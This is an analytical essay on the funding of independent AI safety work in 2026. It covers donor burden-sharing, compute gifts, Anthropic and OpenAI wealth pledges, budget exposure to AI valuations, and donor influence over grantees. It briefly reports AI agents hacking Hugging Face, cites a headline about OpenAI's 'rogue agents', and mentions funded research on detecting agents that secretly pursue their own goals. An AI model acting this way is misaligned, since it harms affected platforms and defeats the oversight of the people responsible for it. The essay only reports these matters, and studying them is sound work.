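A nonprofit can also contribute by being unusually good at its work, which its donors pay for but couldn't do themselves. Smith reports that when AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main groups to analyze the breach. METR prototyped an approach in which a developer adds safeguards as its models reach measured levels of capability, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it.

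Burden-sharing is about costs, so skill doesn't count toward it, even though skill affects results. A country with brilliant generals may contribute more to an alliance's victory than its budget suggests, but its taxpayers don't bear a larger burden because of it.

If we divide credit for results instead, the shares may not add up to the total. Suppose a donor and a research team together produce safety worth 10, and neither can produce anything without the other. Removing either one loses all 10, so each could claim credit for the full amount. Game theorists often use the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. Here it gives each of them 5.

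The answer changes if either the team or the donor can be replaced. If a second team could have produced 8 with the same money, losing the first team reduces the results by only 2. If another donor would have stepped in, losing the first donor doesn't reduce them at all. In a field where one funder supplies over half the money and experienced researchers are scarce, both are hard to replace, and neither deserves all the credit. The hypothesis therefore holds for most of the cost, but it fails if "contribution" means results.

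### Free computing and model access

Companies give nonprofits and governments a lot of non-monetary help. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access to their models. METR describes using "significant free tokens" (text the models process without charge) but does not publish their value, so we can't say how much of its work the companies subsidize this way.

Other gifts have a stated monetary value. Nvidia has pledged $250 million of computing over five years, or $50 million a year, which British cloud companies will deliver. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) lists research groups led by Oxford and University College London, as well as Imperial College London, among the recipients. In dollar terms, Nvidia's annual gift is larger than everything SFF gave in 2025 and more than half of AISI's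 existing budget. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is twice the £100 million that the government is putting in.

These values probably overstate what the companies give up. A credit worth $100 at the list price may cost the company much less to honor if its computers would otherwise stand idle. If the computers are fully booked, each free query displaces a paid one, and the cost is close to $100. The recipient may also gain less than $100. A lab that would have spent only $20 of its own money on the service gains about $20 from the credit, because it can't use the rest to hire a researcher.

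The companies also benefit from what they give. Researchers who learn to work with Nvidia's chips may keep buying them, and when METR tests a developer's models, the developer learns about faults it would otherwise have to find itself.

Even at face value, the help that has a published value does not change who pays for independent AI safety work. Adding Nvidia's $50 million a year to the 2026 philanthropic total lowers Coefficient's share from 54.0% to 52.6%. The British credits come to about $268 million, which Anthropic alone could bring in within a day and a half. METR may be an exception, since free model access could be worth a large part of a small nonprofit's budget.

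### From nonprofits to donors

Once donors are counted, small nonprofits mostly stop being an exception to Olson and Zeckhauser's pattern, in which the largest members pay a disproportionate share, but their donors become one. Among philanthropists, the pattern holds fairly well, since Moskovitz and Tuna have the largest committed fortune and pay over half the bill. But their fortune is small compared with the resources of the companies and states that also benefit. It would have to be $131 billion to match the money Anthropic had on hand, and the British government can tax an entire country.

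This second exception is less certain than the first one seemed. If Anthropic spends as much on research computing as its total costs would allow, it may already pay for as much safety work as all the philanthropists combined, and the usual pattern would partly return. The donors would still give a far larger share of their resources than Anthropic would. They would also pay for work that a company has little reason to fund, such as outside tests of its own models.

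Measuring size by how much each party values a lower risk would remove the exception only if Moskovitz and Tuna valued a lower risk more than the British government does. But the government is responsible for 69 million lives, so if it valued a lower risk less than two donors do, its budget would reflect something other than what its citizens' safety is worth to them.

Berger gives a political explanation for why governments spend so little. He told Smith that philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical argument but that most voters would not support and no market would pay for. He also thinks philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it has trained. On this view, donors are funding the work before governments do, and their share should fall as governments spend more.

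So far, some of the expertise has moved the other way, from government institutes to grant-funded organizations. Berger said government institutes had found it hard to keep staff, and large grants may make that harder. In June 2026, AISI still listed Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist. A month later, Coefficient announced its grant to Irving's new organization, Resolution. The grant is nearly twice AISI's annual budget.

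## How much of the money comes from wealth in frontier AI companies?

Frontier developers seem to leave much of the cost of independent safety work to philanthropists. But these companies have made their founders, employees and early investors very rich, and many of those people have promised to give money away. If enough of that money reaches AI safety groups, the industry could pay for its own scrutiny through its shareholders.

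The OpenAI Foundation is currently the only large AI safety funder whose money clearly comes from a frontier developer. The table shows how much of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects funders to give in 2026 could count as AI company wealth, depending on what we assume about Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna.

| What we count as AI company wealth | Amount in 2026 ($ millions) | Share of the total |
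|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation only | 250 | 13.5% |
| The same, plus all of Tallinn's gifts | 294 | 15.9% |
| The same, plus all of Moskovitz and Tuna's gifts | 1,328 | 71.7% |

The last row is an extreme case, because it assumes that everything the couple gives comes from AI shares. Even the first row is uncertain. If the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it was finalizing in June, its share falls to 7.5%. The table also leaves out employees of AI companies who give through advisers such as Longview.

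### Older fortunes with AI investments

Moskovitz became rich through Facebook and Tallinn through Skype, but both invested early in Anthropic. When the company announced a $124 million funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant. Tallinn had also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. It is unclear how much Anthropic stock Tallinn still holds.

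Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it, a spokesperson told The New York Times. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), an Associated Press article, repeats the statement but gives no figure for the shares' value. The couple did not disclose which nonprofit received the shares.

Since the transfer, the couple no longer gain personally from the shares, but their giving may still depend on Anthropic. If the nonprofit sells shares to fund AI safety grants, that money comes from Anthropic's success, even though the couple made their fortune at Facebook.

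An early stake in an AI company can also become worth more than the fortune that paid for it. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion in spring 2023. At its share price in early December 2026, the company was worth about $2.2 trillion, more than 500 times as much. Early investors gained less because Anthropic has issued many new shares since, but even a hundredfold gain would turn $10 million into $1 billion. Donors' wealth may therefore now depend on something other than what first made them rich. Facebook's owner, Meta, also develops AI models, so even the couple's original fortune depends partly on the value of AI.

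### The founders' pledge

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that all seven co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth. He warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that rich people have an obligation to help solve the problem. Anthropic repeated the pledge in its October filing for an initial public offering (IPO), describing it as 80% of the founders' personal equity in the company.

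The company's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after it raised $81.3 billion in the largest IPO in history, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. The founders held about 1.69 billion shares before the offering, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The latest closing price, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), is $119.68, so the pledge is now worth

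1.69 billion × 0.8 × $119.68 ≈ $162 billion

This assumes the founders sold no shares in the offering. The next table shows how the pledge's value changed during the year. The February figure comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and the late November share price from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

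| Date in 2026 | Basis | Value of the pledge ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| January | Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion per founder | 21 |
| February | Company valuation of $380 billion | 38 |
| October | Latest private share price | 79 |
| November 18 | IPO price of $83 | 112 |
| Late November | Lowest price of $73.85 | 100 |
| December 3 | Latest reported close of $119.68 | 162 |

In less than two weeks, the pledge gained $62 billion in value, or 33 times what Manifund expects all funders to give to AI safety in 2026.

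But the founders have not promised any of this money to AI safety. Amodei's stated reasons concern inequality, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one co-founder would soon donate to a savings program for American children. The founders could also change their minds. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*) and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. The founders can't sell most of their shares for about six months, and some may have to wait until November 2027.

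Other rich people's records give some reason to doubt that these donors will give what they have promised. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The philosopher Leif Wenar is a harsh critic of effective altruism, the movement that shaped many of these donors' views, but he told Transformer that he expects Anthropic's staff to mostly keep their promises.

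Anthropic's founders could give away nearly all their shares without losing control of the company. They are members of a separate company that holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to Anthropic's shareholders, and each can remain a member after giving away 98% of their stock, according to Sataua. A separate trust appoints a majority of Anthropic's board.

### The employee match

Anthropic also matches employees' charitable pledges of shares with shares of its own. It adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each one pledged by newer employees. According to staff, the three-to-one match covers up to half of a person's shares, and the one-to-one match applies to people who joined after about mid-2024.

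Suppose an employee on the older terms owns 1,000 shares and pledges 500. Anthropic adds 1,500, so charities get 2,000 shares, twice as many as the employee owned. If a newer employee makes the same pledge, charities get only 1,000.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share-matching program. Canelakes reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares and the match would add roughly $53 billion. On those figures, Anthropic would add 2.3 shares for each one pledged, which implies that about 65% of the pledged shares came from people on the older terms. At $119.68 a share, the pledges would be worth $29 billion and the match $67 billion.

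These gifts are likely to reach charities sooner than the founders' shares. In February, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of stock, and *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Most of the rest must wait until spring 2027. Employees can't take back shares they have put into a donor-advised fund, but the fund has no deadline for passing them on. Pledged shares can therefore count as a charitable gift years before any AI safety group receives money.

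### Anthropic's own fund

The match is separate from the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced in October. Anthropic gave the fund 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, worth $101 billion at the December price. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline is the IPO price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could make the first addition, worth more than $40 billion, at $124.50 a share. The stock came within $1.32 of that price on December 3.

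Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists possible uses of the fund, including large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic says it does its safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. The fund may therefore pay for little or no independent safety work.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. This structure lets it choose among different forms of giving. Moving shares into the fund is more like setting money aside than giving it away, and Anthropic has not announced when payments will start.

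### The OpenAI Foundation and the $370 billion estimate

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, so it does not have to wait for anyone to keep a pledge. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation held about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion in March 2026. A 26% stake would be worth $222 billion at that valuation, but OpenAI has sold new shares since the restructuring, which probably reduced the foundation's percentage.

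Even by Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026, the foundation's giving to AI safety would be only about 0.1% of $222 billion.

In a May 2026 essay, Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy if both companies went public as planned. If they gave away 10% of it each year, they would give about $37 billion. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Ransohoff thought the annual figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out faster. To give $100 billion a year from a doubled total of $740 billion, they would have to pay out about 13.5% annually.

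Anthropic has gone public, but OpenAI now plans to list in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Ransohoff's estimate already looks low. At Anthropic's December share price, the founders' pledge, the employees' pledges and the match come to about $258 billion, and a 26% stake in OpenAI would raise the total to $480 billion. That total doesn't include the Public Benefit Fund, which did not exist in May.

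The assumed 10% payout is more doubtful. US private foundations generally have to pay out only about 5% of their assets each year, and a 5% payout would halve the annual figure to $18.5 billion. Donors who keep their shares don't have to give anything.

Ransohoff's estimate also covers every cause. If 5% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, that share would match the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026. Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient has "basically no idea" how much Anthropic's donors will eventually give through it, because each donor decides individually.

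### The AI Safety Fund

Frontier developers have also given some money directly to outside safety researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners in late 2023. The fund raised over $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One group of 11 recipients, including Apollo Research, FAR.AI and the University of Toronto, received more than $5 million for work such as detecting AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

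Unlike most of the sums above, this money has reached researchers, but there is very little of it. The four companies paid for only part of it, and Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the McGovern and Packard foundations also contributed. After the fund's original manager announced its closure in June 2025, the forum took over and said it would spend what was left on narrowly defined projects.

The next table separates the promises from the payments. It values Anthropic's shares at $119.68.

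| Source | Wealth promised or set aside | Where the money is | Known grants for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $162 billion | Revocable pledges | No figure |
| Anthropic's employees | $29 billion | Pledged shares, some in donor-advised funds | No figure |
| Anthropic's match | $67 billion | Depends on the employees' pledges | No figure |
| Public Benefit Fund | $101 billion | Company that Anthropic owns | No figure |
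| OpenAI Foundation | Up to about $222 billion | Shares that a nonprofit owns | More than $130 million for AI resilience in preparation in June 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Grant fund | More than $5 million to one group of recipients |

### Is it the company's contribution or the shareholder's?

If we attribute each donation to whoever gives up the money or shares, a founder who donates shares is the contributor. The same was true of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz when he used his Facebook money to pay for Redwood's research, and nobody credits Meta with that work.

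The match is harder to classify. When Anthropic issues new shares for charity, each existing shareholder's stake shrinks slightly. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg therefore treats the company's giving as a cost to its investors. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, according to Dina, so together they would bear roughly $19 billion of a $67 billion match. But some employees regard the match as part of their pay, and if they would have demanded higher salaries without it, they bear some of the cost too.

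Shareholders ultimately pay for everything a company gives, so it is more useful to ask who decided to give it. The founders and employees decide what to do with their own shares, but Anthropic decided to offer the match and create the Public Benefit Fund, and its investors shared the cost whether or not they cared about the causes.

If personal gifts count as the shareholders' contributions rather than the company's, a developer that relies on others to pay for outside tests of its models is still free-riding, even if its founders give away billions. The founders, like Moskovitz and Tuna, would be rich individuals who pay more than their share.

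We could reach the opposite conclusion if we counted the same gifts as Anthropic's contributions. If Anthropic's founders gave 1% of their pledge to AI safety each year, that would be $1.6 billion, almost as much as all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. Anthropic, one of the largest beneficiaries, would then be paying a large share of the cost, as Olson and Zeckhauser's theory predicts. But the gifts would equal only 2.4% of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, and we could not also count them as the founders' own.

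It makes more sense to credit personal gifts to the shareholders and the company's fund to the company. Anthropic can't make its founders give to AI safety, and its competitors' founders don't have to copy them. Under this rule, the Public Benefit Fund could answer the charge of free-riding better than the founders' pledge does, but only if it pays for safety work that benefits people outside the company.

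Also, an AI developer whose shareholders fund safety work could still make the world less safe overall, if its models create more risk than those gifts remove. Similarly, a factory that pollutes a river and pays for a tenth of the cleanup contributes to a public good but still leaves people downstream worse off than if it had never opened.

The founders' wealth could also affect how much existing donors give. In March, Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, put Moskovitz's wealth at a little over a quarter of the founders' pledge, or about $10 billion. Each founder now holds shares worth almost three times that. In the simple giving model with a weight of 0.1 for everyone, seven donors with wealth of 300 each would give 32.8 in total, and only people with wealth above 295 would want to add to it. A donor with 100 would therefore stop giving. Moskovitz is unlikely to do so, because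 real donors respond to each other much less than the model implies, but the example shows how Anthropic's founders could replace the current main donors if they cared about AI safety as much as those donors do.

### Do safety budgets fall when AI valuations fall?

The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the budgets of groups that examine AI companies will rise and fall with those companies' share prices. If AI stocks crash, funding for AI audits could shrink just as the case for them gets stronger.

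If donors give a fixed percentage of their wealth, the percentage fall in a group's budget equals the percentage fall in AI stock prices multiplied by the share of the group's funding that comes from AI stock. A group that gets half its budget from AI shareholders would lose 25% of its budget (0.5 × 0.5) if the shares lost half their value. The table shows how other circumstances would change the result.

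| Situation | From AI shareholders ($ millions) | From other donors ($ millions) | Total ($ millions) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | 5 | 5 | 10 | |
| AI shares fall by 50% | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 25% |
| The same, but AI shareholders had already sold half their shares for cash | 3.75 | 5 | 8.75 | 12.5% |
| AI shares fall by 50% and other donors' wealth by 20% | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 35% |

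The last row matters because AI stocks can pull down the rest of the market. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, worries about AI helped push the main US stock indexes to seven-month lows, according to Stan. But AI stocks and the wider market don't always move together. Four days later, Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4% while the Nasdaq rose by roughly 6%.

An endowment can spread the loss over several years. Suppose the AI shareholders' money comes from a foundation that holds $50 million in AI shares and each year pays out 10% of their average value over the past three years. If the shares halve in price and don't recover, that average falls to $41.7 million in the first year, $33.3 million in the second and $25 million in the third. The foundation's annual payment falls from $5 million to $4.2 million, then $3.3 million, then $2.5 million. The group still loses a quarter of its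 budget by the third year, but it has time to find other donors or shrink its staff without layoffs.

These calculations probably overstate the danger for the biggest AI shareholders, because they give away so little of their wealth. If the OpenAI Foundation's stake lost half its value, the foundation could still give $250 million a year to AI safety by raising the fraction it gives from about 0.1% to 0.2%. At half the December share price, the founders' pledge would still be worth $81 billion. The share price therefore matters less than how much these donors choose to give to AI safety, at least as long as they can sell their shares. Selling is harder for the OpenAI Foundation, because OpenAI's shares do not yet trade on a stock exchange.

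Groups face a greater danger if they start spending before the money arrives. Coefficient is already making larger grants, partly to prepare organizations for new donors, but most of Anthropic's employees can't sell the bulk of their shares until spring. If the share price collapsed before then, a group that had doubled its staff in anticipation might receive much smaller gifts than it expected, or none. Gifts it had already received would be safer. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned Anthropic stock after a crash, whereas grants from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX were clawed back after it collapsed in fraud.

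The harm from losing donations in a crash would depend on why AI shares fell. If AI progress stalled, there might be fewer dangerous new models to test, and a smaller safety budget could cover more of the work needed. But if a serious accident caused the fall, donors would lose money just as governments and the public wanted more independent testing. If progress were unexpectedly fast, AI shares would probably rise, and donors who held them would have more to give as the risk grew. This is a reason for donors to keep some AI shares, and it also applies to nonprofits that invest in AI stocks themselves, such as Epoch AI.

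## Do large donors change what the groups they fund study and say?

A donor who pays for most of a group's work can influence that work without giving orders. Donors can choose groups that already agree with them or publish lists of projects they would like to fund. Groups can guess what a donor wants and act on the guess. People who move between funders, nonprofits and companies can take their views and loyalties with them. The evidence is much better for some of these channels than for others.

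### Choosing groups that agree

Donors can shift the balance of opinion in a field by choosing which groups to fund, even if no group changes its position. Suppose 100 groups work on AI policy and half of them favor a certain law. A donor who also favors it funds 40 of the groups in favor and 10 of those against. If the unfunded groups then close, support for the law rises from 50% to 80% of the field.

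Donors have to choose which groups to fund, but it is harder to tell whether they choose by quality or by opinion. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy grants at Coefficient, addressed complaints about this in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), a series of forum posts under his username. In the discussion that followed, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy.

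He denied that this left conservative groups without money. He said his team had searched for such groups for years and other donors had millions of dollars available for them, but few proposals looked promising. A commenter replied that Good Ventures' preferences gave founders a strong reason not to start conservative groups. Both could be right, because a donor's known preferences can cause a shortage of good applicants, which then seems to explain the lack of grants.

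Shared backgrounds can have a similar effect. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, looked up the AI safety grantmakers at five large funders and found few who had worked in philanthropy outside effective altruism. He had a grievance because his group had struggled to raise money, but anyone can check these work histories. Transformer describes the same overlap between AI companies and the organizations that monitor them. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

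Coefficient acknowledged part of the problem in October 2025, when it published an appeal for more AI safety funders. It conceded that much of the money came from Coefficient itself and asked others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

### Guessing what a donor wants

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, recalls strategy meetings in which organizations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He argues that they have good reason to ask, because one program officer's decision can nearly determine whether a grantee survives. Lewars acknowledges that his advisory firm and small fund could both gain if donors spread their money more widely. He works mostly outside AI and does not say whether any of these meetings involved an AI safety group.

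A group might also ask the question and go ahead with its plan anyway, or drop a bad idea that it would have dropped eventually. To show influence, we would need to know what the group would have done if it had not cared about the answer.

In the discussion of Muehlhauser's posts, a commenter guessed that publicly criticizing Moskovitz or Good Ventures could hurt a group's chances of a grant, even if Coefficient's own staff didn't mind criticism. Such a belief can silence people just as effectively even if it is false, because groups may not want to risk a grant to test it. A funder that welcomes criticism may therefore still receive very little.

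One written example of someone holding back criticism of a funder involves SFF. An evaluator in its 2026 round published a long complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal*, and a second evaluator endorsed it in the comments. The second evaluator said they would wait to write about the matter that concerned them most, because SFF had suggested waiting until September, when it would have a final policy. The request was a mild form of pressure, and the evaluator disclosed it publicly, but it did delay criticism during a dispute about SFF's decisions. Unlike many grantees, the evaluator did not depend on SFF for an organization's budget.

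### Deciding which questions get money

Donors have the most visible influence when they say what they want to pay for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's application page for its 2026 round presented Tallinn's philanthropic priorities as guidance for applicants. These priorities include certification of data centers, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. A group planning to study something else has an obvious reason to study one of these instead.

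In September 2026, Coefficient started Project Tailwind, a similar but much larger program that invites founders to start new AI safety organizations and gives them a list of initiatives Coefficient wants to fund. It offers $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage and up to $200 million or more for an organization ready to grow. If a founder picks an idea from the list, Coefficient, as the donor's adviser, has set the organization's agenda before it exists.

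Many large funders do not take open applications at all. According to Manifund, Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, Macroscopic does not answer most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for AI safety money. In Manifund's table, six funders accept general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, the GTR fund, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, which is

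142 ÷ 1,852 ≈ 7.7%

of the total. For the other 92%, a researcher with an unusual idea usually has to wait for a funder to notice it or make it fit a call for proposals. The true share open to applicants is somewhat higher, because one of Coefficient's teams also accepts general applications for work that advances its goals.

Applicants who choose their topics to match donors' published priorities can also misjudge what donors will fund. SFF expected its Freedom Track to distribute $2 million to $4 million, but recommended $31.22 million, almost half of the main round.

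Donors can help by setting research agendas. A donor who has read hundreds of proposals may notice a gap that no single group can see, and researchers who need a topic may welcome a list of suggestions. But if every group that depends on the donor's money works from that list, they may all miss a risk that the donor overlooked.

### Moving between funders, grantees and companies

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) and now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Transformer reports that he led the development of Anthropic's revised safety policy, published in February 2026. The policy recommends that large AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. Karnofsky also noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do these reviews.

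Joe Carlsmith, who led a research team at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Ajeya Cotra, a longtime researcher and grantmaker at Coefficient, moved to METR.

Money and people have sometimes moved together. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined its board. Jason Matheny founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with Open Philanthropy's money, worked in the Biden White House, and became head of the research organization RAND in 2022. For part of his time at RAND, he was also one of the trustees who help choose Anthropic's board.

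Job moves from grantmakers and nonprofits to companies could affect what groups say. A grantmaker who has gone to work for a company may keep friends among the grantees, who may then find it harder to criticize the company in public. Nonprofit staff may avoid offending a company they would like to join. But people also move because they already agree with their new employer, so a friendly relationship may come from beliefs they shared before the move.

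Carlsmith's case shows that someone can openly criticize the company that pays him and still have a financial reason to favor it. When he left for Anthropic, he wrote that the technology it was building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI as long as he did not speak for the company, except that he would need its approval to write about his own work there. But he also accepted shares, and acknowledged that they could bias his judgment and that the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic might make people less willing to speak out against it.

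We can't tell how common this is from a handful of well-known job moves. We would need to trace the careers of everyone who left the main funders over, say, ten years, and compare the views they expressed before and after leaving.

### PauseAI US and Anthropic

PauseAI US organizes protests and lobbies to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Its director, Holly Elmore, accuses Coefficient of refusing to consider a pause in 2023 because it serves Anthropic's interests. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that Coefficient's staff gave her nonsensical reasons and lied to her.

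Some facts make a conflict of interest plausible. In 2023 Moskovitz and Tuna still owned Anthropic shares, which they moved to a nonprofit two years later, and Karnofsky was married to Amodei. A halt to frontier AI development would have hurt Anthropic badly. But Elmore offers no document or statement showing that any of this affected the decision. She infers the motive from the refusal and the reasons given for it, which she found unconvincing.

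A funder could also refuse for other reasons. One commenter on Elmore's post thought people mostly disagree about practical matters, such as whether a protest movement can win public support and how much useful safety work happens inside companies. Elmore replied that effective altruists judge those matters using assumptions that keep them on good terms with AI companies. If she is right, a funder could be sincere and still biased, and asking what it believes would not reveal the bias.

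Muehlhauser had responded to similar complaints in November 2024, before Elmore published hers. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down most of what it saw, that people could not infer the reason from a refusal, and that most guesses he had heard were wrong. He called frontier companies' safety precautions inadequate and thought that Open Philanthropy's grantees and their senior employees criticized the companies too rarely. He also acknowledged that some groups may prefer other donors because of Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies.

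In another post, Muehlhauser wrote that he had believed since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone will probably die or be severely disempowered. He wanted people who hold such views to argue them "loudly and repeatedly", but he thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working quietly for years. Someone with those beliefs might well refuse to fund a protest group for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's share price.

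Tallinn's record also counts against a simple link between investments and grants. He led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, yet he has helped to pay for Elmore's campaign to stop Anthropic's main work. Elmore names SFF, which Tallinn alone was financing at the time, among her funders. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, recommended a further $200,000 for her group, according to its *PauseAI US* (2026). That is 45% of the $440,000 annual budget Elmore reported.

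Elmore thinks her group is probably healthier than most charities in effective altruism because its money comes from more sources. That may also let it speak more freely. She does not need money from Coefficient, the largest funder in the field, which is part of why she can accuse it of lying. A group that got 90% of its income from Coefficient might suspect the same thing but not say so publicly.

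### The disputes over SFF's 2026 round

In most of the cases so far, nobody can show that funding depended on what a group said. The evidence from SFF's 2026 round comes closer to showing this. SFF asks independent evaluators, called recommenders, to assess applications and compete to persuade the donors to back their choices. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), runs the process and helps make the grants.

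*SFF is very suboptimal* says that SFF tried to introduce confusing eligibility rules that year, partly to avoid funding a large fraction of "advocacy" projects. The author thought the rules wasted evaluators' time and might exclude good projects. A staff member replied in detail about the software and workload, and made some corrections, but did not defend the advocacy rules.

SFC also asked a panel of nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose benefits and harms were in dispute, out of roughly 200 in the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) names four of the nine: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The other five did not agree to be identified. Early messages to evaluators had described the panel as able to veto grants, but SFC later called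 this a miscommunication and said the opinions were only advice.

SFC did not help with some applications that evaluators recommended. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged this in September, along with confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", according to Manifund. SFC does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

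Few people would object to the rule about violence. The rule about public debate is much broader, because people may disagree about whether a message is inflammatory or an honest warning. A group that planned to call a company's product a threat to human survival would have to guess whether SFC would object.

The panel could also discourage disagreement, though less obviously. SFC invited organizations that it had previously recommended for funding or worked with. So that panelists can speak freely, SFC tells evaluators how many panelists supported or opposed each proposal but lets only its staff and the donors see each organization's answers. But a panelist hoping for another grant knows that the donors who would fund it can read its answers, and a group under review may not know that a competitor helped judge it.

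On October 3, 2026, SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation to fund the alignment researcher John Wentworth after learning of public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The donors would not pay the rest of the recommended money, though he had already received an earlier, faster grant.

This is the clearest case here of funding depending on what someone said, since SFF gave the statements as its reason. It does not show that Tallinn or Moskovitz wanted to change anyone's research, and a funder may reasonably refuse to support a person whose remarks it finds abhorrent. But the other recipients in the round learned that someone can lose a grant over a public statement, even after the grant has been announced.

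It is less clear who was responsible for the earlier refusals. SFC says it made those decisions itself, under its right to decline to help with a grant it considers harmful. If that is true, the pressure came from an intermediary, and tracing the money to Tallinn and Moskovitz would not have revealed it.

### Did one donor network steer AI policy?

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that covers the salaries of technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the advisers would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, toward speculative catastrophes. They also warned that the licensing rules some people in the network favored would protect leading companies,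 including Anthropic, from smaller competitors.

A second Politico article, in December, was about RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND defended its independence and confirmed that it had advised on the order.

Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that Horizon ran its fellowship independently. Horizon describes the program as nonpartisan, and its fellows work for the offices that host them. In a later, broader defense, Muehlhauser wrote that his team spends almost no time advocating particular policies and instead funds many groups that often disagree with each other and sometimes want opposite laws. He also mentioned that Horizon fellows regularly worked with Republicans.

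These replies address whether the funder gave orders, but the critics were also worried about which specialists get funded. If a donor pays for specialists in one kind of risk and nobody pays for specialists in another, senators will hear more about the first, even if no fellow takes instructions from the donor. A congressional office that can't afford its own AI expert has a good reason to accept a free one, whatever problem that person knows best.

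The reporting shows that the donors' money bought access to the places where people write policy, but not that the policy would have been different without it. Biden's executive order on AI also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, which critics thought the network would crowd out. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so any influence on it did not last.

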